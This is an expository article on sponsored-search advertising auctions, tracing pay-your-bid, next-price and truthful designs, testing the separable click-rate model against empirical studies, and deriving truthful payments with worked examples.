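# Sponsored-search auctions with one value per advertiser and one weight per slot, and what truthfulness costs in them

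## How search engines sell advertising slots

A search engine uses a sponsored-search auction to decide which ads appear with search results, in what order, and what each advertiser pays. It runs an auction each time somebody enters a search query. Advertisers choose in advance the keywords they want to appear with; a travel agent might choose "Hawaii". When a query matches, the search engine arranges some of the matching ads in a short list of slots. Ads near the top get more clicks, so advertisers compete for the high slots. Google took in $6.14 billion in 2005, over 98 percent of it from auctions of this kind (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz 2006, *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*). The format has since spread beyond search engines, and its users include Amazon, Apple's App Store, Instacart and the job site Indeed (Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz 2024, *Pure-Strategy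 Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction*).

### Clicks, bids and profit

Advertisers in this market pay the search engine a fee only when a user clicks on their ad, which takes the user to their website. A website can instead charge each time it displays an ad (an impression), or only when a visitor goes on to buy something. Maillé, Markakis and colleagues (2012), in *Sponsored search auctions*, describe payment per click as the model in almost all search advertising. Edelman and colleagues see it as a middle ground between these two, since advertisers care about purchases and the search engine cares about what it earns from each page it shows.

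The advertiser submits a bid, the most it agrees to pay for one click on a given keyword. The bid stands until the advertiser changes it, which it can do at any time, so one bid may apply to thousands of searches. The advertiser also has a value per click, the most it would be willing to pay for one. If one visitor in twenty buys something, and each sale brings in $200 above its cost, a click is worth $10. The search engine sees the bid but not the value. The two can differ, and much of the theory of these auctions is about that difference.

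An advertiser's profit is its number of clicks times the difference between its value per click and its price per click. Varian (2009), in *Online Ad Auctions*, prefers to call this "surplus" because it leaves out the advertiser's fixed costs. From a sample of Google's auctions, Varian estimated that advertisers got clicks worth 2 to 2.3 times what they spent.

Edelman and colleagues give an example with two slots on a page and three advertisers. The first slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100, regardless of whose ads fill them. A click is worth $10 to advertiser 1, $4 to advertiser 2 and $2 to advertiser 3. Suppose advertiser 1 has the first slot at $4 a click and advertiser 2 has the second at $2. Advertiser 1 then makes 200 × ($10 − $4) = $1,200 an hour, and advertiser 2 makes 100 × ($4 − $2) = $200. The search engine's revenue is the sum of their payments, $800 + $200 =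 $1,000 an hour.

Welfare is the total value of the clicks to the advertisers who receive them. Here it is 200 × $10 + 100 × $4 = $2,400 an hour. Payments don't change this total because they only move money from advertisers to the search engine, so the two advertisers' profits and the search engine's revenue add up to the same $2,400. Welfare does depend on which advertiser gets which slot. Swapping advertisers 1 and 2 lowers it to 200 × $4 + 100 × $10 = $1,800 an hour. This measure leaves out the people searching, although a page of irrelevant ads is clearly worse for them.

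### One slot: the second-price auction

When only one slot is for sale, a second-price auction makes bidding truthfully the best strategy. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose only the first slot, with its 200 clicks, is for sale. If all three advertisers bid their values, advertiser 1 wins, pays $4 a click and makes $1,200 an hour. It can't do better with a different bid, because any bid above $4 wins at the same price and any bid below $4 loses the slot. Advertiser 2 gets nothing by bidding $4, but to win it would have to bid above $10 and pay $10 a click for clicks worth $4 each.

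The general proof, in the lecture notes *auctions intro*, has two cases. Let *v* be a bidder's value and *B* the highest bid among its rivals.

- If *v* is less than *B*, the bidder can win only by paying *B*, which is more than the thing is worth to it. The best available result is to lose and pay nothing, and a bid of *v* achieves that.
- If *v* is greater than *B*, winning brings a profit of *v* − *B*. No bid can bring more, since the price is *B* regardless, and a bid of *v* wins.

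(If the two are equal, the bidder gains zero whether it wins or loses.) Bidding *v* is therefore best in every case, and the bidder never loses money by it or needs to know which case it is in.

Economists call an auction truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if bidding one's true value is best whatever the others bid. This is a strong requirement, because under many rules an honest bid is a good response only to particular sets of rival bids. Truthfulness also serves welfare, because if everyone bids honestly, the highest bidder is the one who values the slot most.

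Under the more obvious rule, the winner pays its own bid. Advertiser 1 would then win with a bid of $10 but make no profit. It would much rather bid $4.01, but to find that number it has to learn or guess advertiser 2's bid, and advertiser 2 has just as much reason to watch advertiser 1. The first auctions for search advertising used this rule, with many slots on sale at once.

### From flat fees to pay-your-bid

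Web advertising began without auctions. In October 1994 HotWired, the website of *Wired* magazine, ran banner ads for twelve brands at a flat $10,000 a month, roughly the price of a page in the printed magazine. Its former staff recall in Digiday's *‘The beginning of a giant industry’* that HotWired promised no particular amount of traffic. Sellers soon settled on charging for a fixed number of impressions, usually counted in thousands. Edelman and colleagues describe a slow business in which advertisers and sellers negotiated each contract separately, for a minimum of a few thousand dollars a month.

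GoTo.com, a Californian company that later took the name Overture and became part of Yahoo, replaced negotiation with a standing auction. Economists usually date the auction's design to 1997. The company was founded late that year, and its site officially opened on June 1, 1998, according to InternetNews' *GoTo.com Adds Inktomi Search Functions* (1998). Advertisers bid a price per click for each keyword, GoTo listed them from the highest bid to the lowest, and each advertiser paid its own bid for every click.

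The rule was easy to understand, and small firms could afford to take part. By the spring of 2000 GoTo had more than 25,000 paying advertisers, compared with 3,550 at Yahoo a few months earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Pay-Per-Click Concept Gets GoTo.com Farther* gives some of the prices. The top listing for "golf clubs" cost $1.48 a click and the hundredth cost one cent. For "heart disease", the medical site Drkoop.com paid $1.01 for first place and the site in second paid $1.00. The pay-your-bid rule should produce a one-cent gap like this, since the top bidder gains nothing by paying more than a cent above the second.

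### Why the bids never settled

When every advertiser pays its own bid, advertisers can keep outbidding each other. In the earlier example, where the two slots get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, suppose advertiser 3 bids its full $2. Advertiser 2 bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, and advertiser 1 needs to bid only $2.02 to sit above it. Advertiser 2 can then double its clicks by paying two cents more per click, so it bids $2.03, advertiser 1 replies with $2.04, and so on.

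Edelman and colleagues end the example there, but its numbers imply that the bids stop climbing when advertiser 1 reaches $3.00. Advertiser 2 can always get the second slot by bidding $2.01, which earns it 100 × ($4 − $2.01) = $199 an hour. Taking the first slot with a bid of $2.99 earns it $202, but outbidding advertiser 1's $3.00 would take a bid of $3.01 and earn only $198. Advertiser 2 therefore drops back to $2.01. Advertiser 1 is then paying almost a dollar more than it needs to, so it cuts its bid to $2.02, and the bids start climbing again.

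| Stage | Advertiser 1 bids | Advertiser 2 bids | Who has the first slot | Revenue per hour | Welfare per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $2.02 | $2.01 | Advertiser 1 | $605 | $2,400 |
| Advertiser 2 jumps over | $2.02 | $2.03 | Advertiser 2 | $608 | $1,800 |
| Advertiser 1 replies | $2.04 | $2.03 | Advertiser 1 | $611 | $2,400 |
| Top of the climb | $3.00 | $2.99 | Advertiser 1 | $899 | $2,400 |
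| Advertiser 2 gives up | $3.00 | $2.01 | Advertiser 1 | $801 | $2,400 |
| Advertiser 1 follows it down | $2.02 | $2.01 | Advertiser 1 | $605 | $2,400 |

In the language of game theory the auction has no equilibrium in fixed bids: there is no set of bids from which nobody would gain by moving alone. If the top bid is more than a cent above the next, the top bidder wants to come down. If the gap is exactly a cent, the lower bidder wants either to jump over or to retreat, and a retreat opens the gap again. (Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz show that a stable outcome can return if ad quality, the readiness of users to click on a particular ad, varies randomly from one search to the next.)

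If every move in the cycle takes equally long, advertiser 2 holds the first slot 49% of the time, although clicks are worth far more to advertiser 1. This lowers average welfare from $2,400 an hour to about $2,106. The search engine collects about $752 an hour on average.

Something close to this happened on a large scale. In *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Ostrovsky and Edelman used Yahoo's data on every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. For most keywords and in most periods, they found that the leading bids formed a sawtooth over time, rising slowly in one-cent steps, dropping suddenly and then rising again.

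Raising a bid by a cent every few minutes is tedious, so advertisers used software to do it. Overture offered its own "autobid" system. The advertiser entered a maximum bid, and the program raised the bid one cent at a time to get the best position it could within that limit, then lowered it whenever a lower bid would hold the same position. Two such programs bidding on one keyword were enough to produce the sawtooth.

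Advertisers who could change their bids faster gained an advantage. Edelman and colleagues suppose that advertiser 1 has a fast robot while advertisers 2 and 3 are people who change their bids at most once a day. Advertiser 2 gains nothing by bidding above $2.01, because the robot outbids it almost at once and advertiser 2 stays in the second slot and pays more for it. So advertiser 2 stays at $2.01, advertiser 1 pays $2.02, and the search engine collects $605 an hour. It would still collect $605 if clicks were worth ten times as much to advertisers 1 and 2. Spending on robots also creates no additional clicks.

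It is harder to say how much revenue Overture lost. Ostrovsky and Edelman took each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its value per click and computed what a truthful auction would have earned. For keywords that averaged ten or more bidders, it would have earned at least 7 percent more than Overture did. For most keywords it would have earned less, on average about two thirds of actual revenue. They treat these figures as lower bounds, since an advertiser's value may be well above anything it bid, and they consider the crowded keywords the better guide because the number of bidders was growing. That is reasonable, but the evidence against pay-your-bid auctions is still stronger on instability and waste than on lost revenue.

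### Google's next-price rule

Google began selling clicks by auction in February 2002, under the name AdWords Select. Its design differed from Overture's in two ways. It ranked ads by a combination of the bid and how often users clicked on the ad, so the highest bid no longer guaranteed the top slot. And a feature that Google (2002) called the Discounter cut each advertiser's price to the lowest possible amount, which in practice meant the smallest bid that would have kept its slot. Because the system did this automatically, advertisers no longer had to lower their own bids to a cent above the next one. Overture later switched to a next-price rule too.

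With one slot, the next-price rule is the second-price auction, so honest bidding is optimal, but with several slots it is not always optimal. Advertisers seem to have noticed this. In the spring of 2005, when both Google and Yahoo used the next-price rule, Ostrovsky and Edelman recorded the top ad for ten search phrases about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks. The median time an ad stayed on top was 14 minutes on each search engine. The evidence is indirect because they could not see the bids. But the worth of a click on "arthritis" surely does not change several times an hour, so the frequent changes suggest that advertisers were not simply bidding what a click was worth to them.

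Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, recall that a few months after Google launched its next-price auction, Eric Veach, the engineer mainly responsible for it, worked out a way to sell all the slots truthfully. Google considered switching in the summer of 2002 but decided against it. The existing auction was growing so fast that it took up the engineers' time, the new one was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise the bids they had grown used to. These reasons concern the difficulty of switching, not the logic of the truthful auction. Economists and computer scientists have since studied whether a search engine can sell several slots at once so that an honest bid is always best, and what it has to give up to do so.

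## The model: one value per advertiser, one weight per slot

The standard model of a slot auction describes each advertiser almost entirely by what a click is worth to it. Edelman and colleagues and Varian (*Position Auctions*, 2005) arrived at this model independently.

A results page has *k* slots, and *n* advertisers compete for them. An advertiser can win at most one slot, and a slot holds one ad. Advertiser *i* has a value per click, *v*ᵢ, which only it knows. Slot *j* has a slot weight, *x*ⱼ, which everybody knows. The weight is the number of clicks an ad in that slot can expect in some fixed period, such as an hour. Higher slots get more clicks:

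*x*₁ > *x*₂ > … > *x*ₖ > 0

Having slot *j* is worth *v*ᵢ × *x*ⱼ to advertiser *i*, and its profit is that amount minus whatever it pays. An advertiser without a slot gets no clicks, so it does no harm to imagine it in an extra slot of weight zero. (Some authors use the probability of a click as the weight, as in Brown University's *Sponsored Search* (2025). This changes only the units.)

For the three advertisers and two slots of the earlier example, the hourly values are:

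| | Slot 1 (200 clicks) | Slot 2 (100 clicks) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 ($10 a click) | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Advertiser 2 ($4 a click) | $800 | $400 |
| Advertiser 3 ($2 a click) | $400 | $200 |

One number per row and one per column determine the whole table. That saves little here, but with ten advertisers and eight slots, 18 numbers determine 80 entries. Each row is also a multiple of every other row, so all three advertisers value the first slot twice as much as the second.

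In the general assignment problem, which Shapley and Shubik analyzed in 1972, all 80 entries could be unrelated, so each advertiser would have to report a whole row. In the slot model, each advertiser needs to report only one per-click bid, because the search engine has the slot weights and can multiply the bid by each one to get the row.

### Why sorting by value is best

The arrangement with the highest welfare puts the advertiser with the highest value per click in the first slot, the next highest in the second, and so on. To prove it, take any arrangement that breaks this order. Somewhere an advertiser with value *a* sits in a slot of weight *x*, while an advertiser with a higher value *b* sits lower, in a slot of weight *y*. Together they contribute *ax* + *by* to welfare. If they swap places they contribute *bx* + *ay*, and the gain is

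(*bx* + *ay*) − (*ax* + *by*) = (*b* − *a*)(*x* − *y*).

Both brackets are positive, so the swap raises welfare, and it leaves everybody else where they were. The argument also covers a high-value advertiser with no slot at all, for which *y* is zero. An arrangement that is out of order therefore can't be the best one. Since there are only finitely many arrangements, one of them must be the best, and it has to be sorted by value. (Two advertisers with equal values can go in either order.)

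The example has six ways to fill both slots:

| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Welfare per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | Advertiser 2 | $2,400 |
| Advertiser 1 | Advertiser 3 | $2,200 |
| Advertiser 2 | Advertiser 1 | $1,800 |
| Advertiser 3 | Advertiser 1 | $1,400 |
| Advertiser 2 | Advertiser 3 | $1,000 |
| Advertiser 3 | Advertiser 2 | $800 |

The sorted arrangement gives the optimum, $2,400 an hour. Swapping its two winners reduces this by ($10 − $4) × (200 − 100) = $600 an hour, the same amount the pay-your-bid auction lost whenever advertiser 2 took the top slot.

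The proof uses only the order of the weights. If the second slot got 199 clicks instead of 100, the same arrangement would still be best. A search engine can therefore find the best arrangement without measuring the weights, although it needs them to calculate truthful prices. The bids must be in the same order as the values.

### Ad quality and ranking by score

So far every ad gets the same number of clicks in a given slot. In practice users click on some ads more than others, so the model adds a second public number, ad quality. If ad *i* has quality *e*ᵢ, it gets *e*ᵢ × *x*ⱼ clicks in slot *j*. Click rates of this form are called separable, because one factor depends only on the ad and the other only on the slot.

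Advertiser *i*'s value for slot *j* is now *v*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ × *x*ⱼ. The product *v*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ is still one number per advertiser, so the table has the same structure as before and the swapping proof still works. Welfare is highest when the search engine sorts advertisers by value times quality. The search engine has their bids but not their values, so it sorts by bid times quality, often called the ad's score.

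Suppose users click on advertiser 2's ad three times as often as on the others, so its quality is 3 and theirs is 1. Advertiser 2's score is 4 × 3 = 12, against 10 for advertiser 1. Ranking by bid alone puts advertiser 1 on top and yields 200 × $10 + 300 × $4 = $3,200 an hour. Ranking by score puts advertiser 2 on top and yields 600 × $4 + 100 × $10 = $3,400 an hour. In 2006 Yahoo still ranked by bid alone, while Google ranked by score.

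Under the next-price rule, an advertiser still pays the smallest bid that keeps its slot, which is now the next score down divided by its ad's own quality. Advertiser 2 needs a score of at least 10, so it pays $10 ÷ 3 = $3.33 a click. Its 600 clicks an hour cost $2,000, the same total that an ad of quality 1 would pay for the first slot with a $10 bid below it.

Edelman and colleagues show that results on strategic bidding for ads of equal quality also apply to ads of unequal quality, once each advertiser's bid and value are multiplied by its quality. A set of bids is a stable outcome under score ranking exactly when the rescaled bids are a stable outcome of the basic model with the rescaled values.

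The welfare result also requires the quality number to measure clicks. Google's score began as an estimated click rate, but it later included other factors, such as the relevance of the ad's text and the quality of the advertiser's website. Ranking by such a score may still be sensible, since good websites benefit users, but it no longer maximizes the value of clicks to advertisers.

### Do all advertisers rank the slots alike?

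In the model, every advertiser prefers slot 1 to slot 2 and slot 2 to slot 3. This fails if clicks lower on the page are worth much more to some advertiser. Suppose the first slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100, and a click is worth $2 to advertiser 3 in the first slot but $5 in the second. The first slot is worth $400 an hour to advertiser 3 and the second $500, so raising its bid can only move it toward the slot it values less.

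In 2004 the online advertising firm Atlas DMT found about a tenfold difference in potential traffic between the first and tenth ranks, and a 40 percent drop between the first two ranks on Google, according to ClickZ's *Higher Paid Search Rank Not Always Better, Study Says*. Comparisons like this mix the effect of the slot with the effect of the ad, because attractive ads, which would draw many clicks anyway, earn high scores and so end up in high slots.

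Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, separated the effect of the slot from the effect of the ad. They obtained Google data for four large retailers that had been competitors until one bought the rest, so they could see the bids and scores of rivals in the same auctions. They compared cases where an ad barely outscored its neighbor with cases where it barely fell short. Ads in the two groups should be nearly alike, so a difference in clicks must come mostly from the slot.

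The effects were much smaller than simple averages suggest, sometimes a third or a quarter as large. Zimmerman (2015) reports the sizes in *Sridhar Narayanan*, an article for Stanford's business school. At the time, Google showed ads above the search results and in a column to their right, and the top slot in each place got about 20 percent more clicks than the one below it. Moving up from the fourth slot to the third brought 10.7 percent more clicks, and moving from the seventh to the sixth brought 19.5 percent more. Moving from the third to the second, or from the eighth to the seventh, brought no increase. So the weights seem to be in the right order, with some ties. Ties don't affect the sorting argument, because swapping two ads between slots with equal weights changes nothing.

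A slot that gets more clicks could still bring in less revenue if fewer of those clicks lead to purchases. Agarwal, Hosanagar and Smith, in *Location, Location, Location*, ran a field experiment in the summer of 2009 with an online seller of pet products. For 45 days they placed random bids on 68 of its Google keywords, which moved its ads around among the top seven slots. Ads in lower slots got fewer clicks, but a larger share of those clicks led to a purchase. For specific keywords, which point to a particular product and not a broad category, that share rose enough that an ad brought in more revenue in a lower slot than at the top. Their explanation is that people who are only looking for information click on the first ads they see, while serious buyers look further and tend to buy from a site they visited late.

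If this pattern held generally, advertisers on many keywords would rank the slots in roughly reverse order. But the evidence is thin. The averages in the data imply about 3,600 clicks and only about 60 purchases in the whole experiment. Randomizing one advertiser's bids also doesn't make its slot fully random, because the slot depends on rivals' bids too. Narayanan and Kalyanam warn that such randomization cannot remove this bias. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern at a second retailer, which sold women's clothing, but there they had only ordinary campaign records. When they included a wider range of slots, the upward trend disappeared.

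The model fails more clearly outside the traditional results page. Microsoft began testing ads inside the answers of Bing's AI search in 2023, and the AI search company Perplexity followed in 2024. *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2025) points out that when an ad sits inside a passage of text, the surrounding subject matters as well as the rank. If an answer about a trip to Rome discusses flights first and hotels second, an airline will want the first slot and a hotel the second, so no single ordering of the slots suits both.

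### Is a click worth the same in every slot?

The model requires a click to bring an advertiser the same profit in every slot, which is stricter than requiring all advertisers to prefer higher slots. Suppose the first slot gets 200 clicks and the second gets 100. Advertiser 1 values every click at $10. Advertiser 2 sells something people buy on impulse from the first ad they see, so a click is worth $9 to it in the first slot and $4 in the second. Sorting puts advertiser 1 on top, since $10 is more than either of advertiser 2's values, and yields 200 × $10 + 100 × $4 = $2,400. The reverse order yields 200 × $9 + 100 × $10 = $2,800. Both advertisers prefer the first slot, but it makes a bigger difference to advertiser 2, and a single bid can't reflect that difference.

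Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that one bid per keyword rules out such differences, but say the limitation is apparently too small to justify more complicated bidding. They cite Brooks's 2004 industry report, *How Search Engine Rank Impacts Conversions*, which they read as finding only moderate differences in purchase rates between slots.

"Moderate" is a generous summary of the Atlas data behind the report, which covered more than 41 million clicks on 400,000 keywords in July and August 2004. ClickZ reports that for keywords with many clicks, purchase rates were generally lower in lower slots. Among the 80 percent of keywords with the fewest clicks, lower slots often had higher purchase rates than the top one. For these keywords, purchase rates on Google were about 30 percent higher at ranks 8 to 10, while on Overture they held steady across the top ten. These figures are also raw averages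 over different ads, so they have the same problem as the raw click figures.

Google addressed the question five years later in *Conversion Rates Don't Vary Much with Ad Position* (Varian 2009), which used a statistical model to estimate how an ad's purchase rate would change if the ad moved to another slot. On pages with 11 ads, the rate varied by less than 5 percent across slots. An ad with a purchase rate of 1 percent in the best slot would have a rate of about 0.95 percent in the worst. This is the best support for the assumption, since Google could observe a vast number of ads. But Varian was Google's chief economist, the post doesn't explain the statistical model, and rises for some advertisers could cancel out falls for others in the average.

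Outside researchers disagree even about the direction of rank's effect. Ghose and Yang (2009), whose work Agarwal and colleagues discuss, found that purchase rates fall down the page at a large retailer with several hundred shops. Their data covered ranks 1 to 131, and some of the retailer's online visitors may have bought in a shop later. *How Search Engine Advertising Affects Sales over Time* (2020) reports that rank has no effect on sales. But that analysis also includes click rates and purchase rates as predictors, so it is weak evidence on whether rank changes either of them.

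The model can still hold when purchase rates differ between slots. Suppose clicks in the second slot are worth 5 percent less to every advertiser. The second column of the table falls to $950, $380 and $190, and each row is still a multiple of the others, as if the second slot had 95 clicks instead of 100. The model fails only when the value of a click changes by different percentages down the page for advertisers in the same auction.

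This greatly weakens the Atlas result. It shows a difference between popular and rare keywords, and each keyword has its own auction and weights. The pet-products experiment followed one advertiser, so it doesn't show whether that advertiser's rivals had the same pattern. If they did, one number could still describe each advertiser, but the order of the slots would be wrong, and for specific keywords the search engine would give its highest bidder the least valuable slot.

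#### What the bids reveal

Bids can also be used to test the assumption, because an advertiser's choice of slot reveals something about its values. Börgers, Cox and colleagues (2008), in *Equilibrium Bids in Sponsored Search Auctions*, recorded the bids on Overture for five search terms ("broadband", "flower", "loan", "outsourcing" and "refinance") every 15 minutes from February to May 2004. They assumed that whenever an advertiser changed its bid, it picked the best slot available at the current prices. They looked for values per click that could explain all of its choices.

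Suppose the first of two slots gets 1.5 times as many clicks as the second, and an advertiser takes the first at $5 a click when it could have had the second at $3. If its value per click *v* is the same in both slots, the choice makes sense only if 1.5 × (*v* − 5) is at least *v* − 3, so *v* must be at least $9. Later the prices rise to $8 and $7, and the advertiser takes neither slot, so *v* can be at most $7. No single value per click fits both choices, but a value of $7 in the first slot and $5 in the second does.

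A constant value per click fitted 16 percent of the observations that some set of values could explain. A value per click that declined down the page fitted 98 percent, and one that declined by at least 5 percent from each slot to the next fitted 97 percent. Börgers and colleagues conclude that the constant-value assumption fails in practice.

The gap between 16 and 98 percent overstates the case for declining values, however. A declining pattern has five numbers to adjust and a constant value has one, so the declining pattern will fit more often even if the true value is constant. The analysis also had no click data for individual advertisers and relied on the assumption that each slot got 1.5 times the clicks of the next for everyone. If clicks fell faster, advertisers would pay extra for high slots to get more clicks, and this would appear in the analysis as a higher value per click.

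The data also fit Börgers and colleagues' equilibrium assumption poorly. Of the 71 advertisers whose average rank was in the top five, only 21 made choices that passed a first consistency check over the whole period, and those 21 had placed about three bids each. For the others, they had to cut the record into stretches averaging 1.34 days, and even then only half of the observations passed the full test. Values may have changed from day to day, or advertisers may have made mistakes. Either would make it hard to measure how a click's value varies by slot.

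Google's data gave the opposite result. In *Position Auctions*, Varian assumed constant values and separable click rates, which imply that in a stable outcome the cost of each additional click rises as one moves up the page. If it fell anywhere, some advertiser would be passing up cheap clicks to buy expensive ones. To test this, Varian took 2,425 auctions from a single day, each with at least five ads, and calculated how far Google's measurements of ad quality would have to be wrong for every auction to fit. The average error needed was 5.8 percent, and the median was 4.8 percent.

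Varian had actual click rates, which Börgers and colleagues lacked, but used only one day's auctions and fitted each separately, so the test didn't require an advertiser to be consistent from one auction to the next. It would probably also miss a moderate decline in value down the page, since extra clicks near the top would still cost more. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the simple model describes prices at one moment fairly well but does much worse at explaining one advertiser's choices over several weeks.

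### Do all ads lose clicks at the same rate?

If click rates are separable, every ad loses the same proportion of its clicks when it moves down a slot. A well-known brand is an exception. Suppose its ad gets 110 clicks in the first slot and 100 in the second, because people who want that brand will find it in either place. An unknown shop gets 100 clicks in the first slot and only 40 in the second. Each advertiser values a click at $4. If the search engine measures ad quality by clicks in the first slot, the brand scores higher and goes first, for a total value of 110 × $4 + 40 × $4 = $600. Putting the shop first gives 100 × $4 + 100 × $4 = $800.

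The top slot should go to the ad whose value rises most when it moves up. If click rates are separable, meaning that every ad's clicks scale by the same slot weights, this is always the ad with the highest score, so sorting ads by score gives the best arrangement. *Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization* (2023) uses this property, which lets a search engine find the best arrangement by predicting only how often users would click on each ad in the first slot. Without separability, the search engine would need a prediction for each combination of ad and slot.

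Edelman and colleagues had no data to test the assumption. They inferred that departures from it were small from the fact that neither Google nor Yahoo took account of them. This is weak evidence, because a search engine might also ignore an effect that is hard to measure, or one it could correct for only by making the auction harder to explain.

Goldman and Rao (2015), in *Experiments as Instruments*, tested separability directly, using experiments that a major search engine was already running for its own business purposes. Such experiments move ads up and down for reasons unrelated to the ads' appeal, so the resulting changes in clicks show the effect of the slot itself. Across a broad range of advertisers, they strongly rejected separability. The effect of position differed by up to 100 percent between types of ad. When people searched for a brand by name, competitors gained much more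 from a higher slot than the brand itself did. On generic searches, less-known websites and higher-quality ones gained more. Narayanan and Kalyanam also found stronger effects for smaller advertisers, using quite different data and methods.

This is more damaging to the model than the evidence on purchase rates, because the differences are between ads that compete on the same page. Even so, a twofold difference in the effect of position can cause a fairly small loss of welfare when the effects themselves are modest, as the 20 percent gain for top slots suggests. For example, suppose moving up from the second slot to the first raises one ad's clicks by 20 percent and another's by 40 percent. In the first slot, each would be worth $140 an hour to its advertiser. In the second, they would be worth about $117 and $100. The two scores are tied, so a search engine that assumes separability has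 no basis for choosing between the ads. The right order yields $257 an hour and the wrong one $240, a loss of about 6 percent. If the scores were far apart, sorting by score would get the order right in spite of the error. Goldman and Rao, however, say their findings "raise serious concerns" about the efficiency of the auction search engines use.

Separability remains common in research. In *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026), an ad's click rate is the product of a slot effect, an advertiser effect and an effect for the type of user. The slot and advertiser effects come from a regression on daily click rates. The regression gives every advertiser the same slot effects and doesn't let them rise from the top of the page to the bottom, so it can't test either assumption. Auctions that drop separability need a different way of assigning advertisers to slots.

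### Weights that depend on the neighbors

The last assumption is that the slot weights are known and that a slot gets the same clicks whichever ads appear in the other slots. Börgers and colleagues question the second part because an ad in second place may attract more clicks beneath one from a large, well-known company than beneath one from a small, unfamiliar company. They leave this effect out of their model, partly because they had too little data to measure it.

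An ad at the top can also satisfy most of the people who click on it and take clicks away from the ad below. Suppose a click is worth $8 to advertiser 2 instead of $4, and the second slot gets only 40 clicks an hour when advertiser 1 is above it, but the usual 100 when advertiser 2 is. Sorting by value gives 200 × $10 + 40 × $8 = $2,320 an hour. The reverse order gives 200 × $8 + 100 × $10 = $2,600. Giving each advertiser a separate value for each slot can't fix this, because the value of the second slot now depends on which ad is in the first.

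A search engine also has to estimate the weights, along with the quality of each ad, from clicks on the ads it chose to show. What it learns from one auction affects the prices in the next.

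## Prices that make truthful bidding optimal

Sorting advertisers by bid gives the best arrangement only if they bid honestly, and they do so only if the prices make honesty their best strategy. When each bidder has one private number, economists know exactly which prices do this. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved the result for the sale of a single object to bidders who care about their average profit over all the values their rivals might have. Archer and Tardos (2001), in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, extended it to a stricter kind of truthfulness, where honesty must be best whatever the others bid. Their bidders were computers taking on jobs, each with a private cost per unit of work. Archer and Tardos note that the same result holds for bidders with a private benefit per unit, and an advertiser buying clicks is such a bidder.

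### A higher bid must never bring fewer clicks

An auction has an allocation rule, which uses the bids to arrange the ads, and a payment rule, which uses the bids to set the charges. For one advertiser, with its rivals' bids held fixed, let *C*(*b*) be the clicks it gets if it bids *b*, and *P*(*b*) its total payment. If its value per click is *v*, its profit is *v* × *C*(*b*) − *P*(*b*).

Suppose the auction is truthful, and compare a low value *y* with a high value *z*. An advertiser whose value is *z* must not gain by bidding *y*, and one whose value is *y* must not gain by bidding *z*:

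*z* × *C*(*z*) − *P*(*z*) ≥ *z* × *C*(*y*) − *P*(*y*)

*y* × *C*(*y*) − *P*(*y*) ≥ *y* × *C*(*z*) − *P*(*z*)

Rearranging the two inequalities gives a lower and an upper limit on the extra payment:

*y* × [*C*(*z*) − *C*(*y*)] ≤ *P*(*z*) − *P*(*y*) ≤ *z* × [*C*(*z*) − *C*(*y*)]

Roughgarden (2013), in *Myerson's Lemma*, calls this the "payment difference sandwich". The left end can't be larger than the right end, and *y* is smaller than *z*, so *C*(*z*) must be at least *C*(*y*). An allocation rule is called monotone if, as here, raising one's bid never lowers one's clicks. A rule that isn't monotone can't be truthful at any prices.

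For example, suppose a search engine has one slot with 200 clicks and gives it to the second-highest bidder. An advertiser whose rivals bid $4 and $2 wins with a bid of $3 and loses with a bid of $10. If it values a click at $3, the slot is worth $600 to it, and it will bid truthfully only if winning costs at most $600 more than losing. If it values a click at $10, the slot is worth $2,000, and it will bid truthfully only if winning costs at least $2,000 more than losing. No payment rule can satisfy both conditions.

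Sorting ads by bid is monotone, because a higher bid can only move an ad up the page. Sorting by bid times quality, or by bid times any other number that doesn't depend on the bid, is also monotone.

### Reading the payment off a graph

In the running example, the slots get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and advertisers 1, 2 and 3 value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If advertisers 2 and 3 bid honestly, advertiser 1 gets no clicks with a bid below $2, 100 clicks with a bid between $2 and $4, and 200 clicks with a bid above $4. Its clicks plotted against its bid form a staircase:

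```
clicks
  200 │               ┌───────────────────────┐
      │   $400 paid   │       $600 kept       │
      │               │                       │
  100 │       ┌───────┘                       │
      │ $200  │           $800 kept           │
      │ paid  │                               │
    0 └───────┴───────────────────────────────┴── bid
      0       $2      $4                      $10
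```

If an advertiser that gets no clicks pays nothing, the sandwich determines what advertiser 1 pays at every bid. Two bids on the same step bring the same clicks, so both ends of the sandwich are zero and the payments are equal. A bid of $4.01 brings 100 more clicks than a bid of $3.99, so it must cost between $399 and $401 more. As both bids approach $4, this range narrows to $400. The step at $2 must likewise cost 100 × $2 = $200, so advertiser 1 must pay $600 an hour for the two steps together. On the graph, this is the area to the left of the staircase, up to the height the advertiser has reached. *Single-Parameter Mechanisms* (Kesselheim, 2020) gives the full argument for any allocation that rises in steps.

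Only these payments could make truthful bidding optimal, and it remains to check that they do. Advertiser 1 in effect faces two blocks of 100 clicks, one at $2 a click and one at $4. It gets every block priced below its bid, so a truthful bid buys exactly the blocks worth more to it than they cost. Bidding truthfully, advertiser 1 pays $600 for clicks worth $2,000, a gain of $1,400. If it bid $3, it would get only the first block and gain $800.

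Overbidding doesn't help either. Advertiser 2 faces rival bids of $10 and $2, so its blocks cost $2 and $10 a click. With a truthful bid of $4, it buys the cheaper block for $200 and makes a profit of $200 an hour. If it bid $11 to get the first slot, it would pay another $1,000 for clicks worth $400 to it and lose $400 an hour overall.

The check works for every monotone rule. If the staircase went down somewhere, an advertiser raising its bid past that point would have to hand back clicks for a refund below their value to it, and would do better to bid less. So payments that make a rule truthful exist exactly when the rule is monotone. The general formula, which also covers curves without steps, is

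*P*(*b*) = *b* × *C*(*b*) − (the area under the curve from 0 to *b*).

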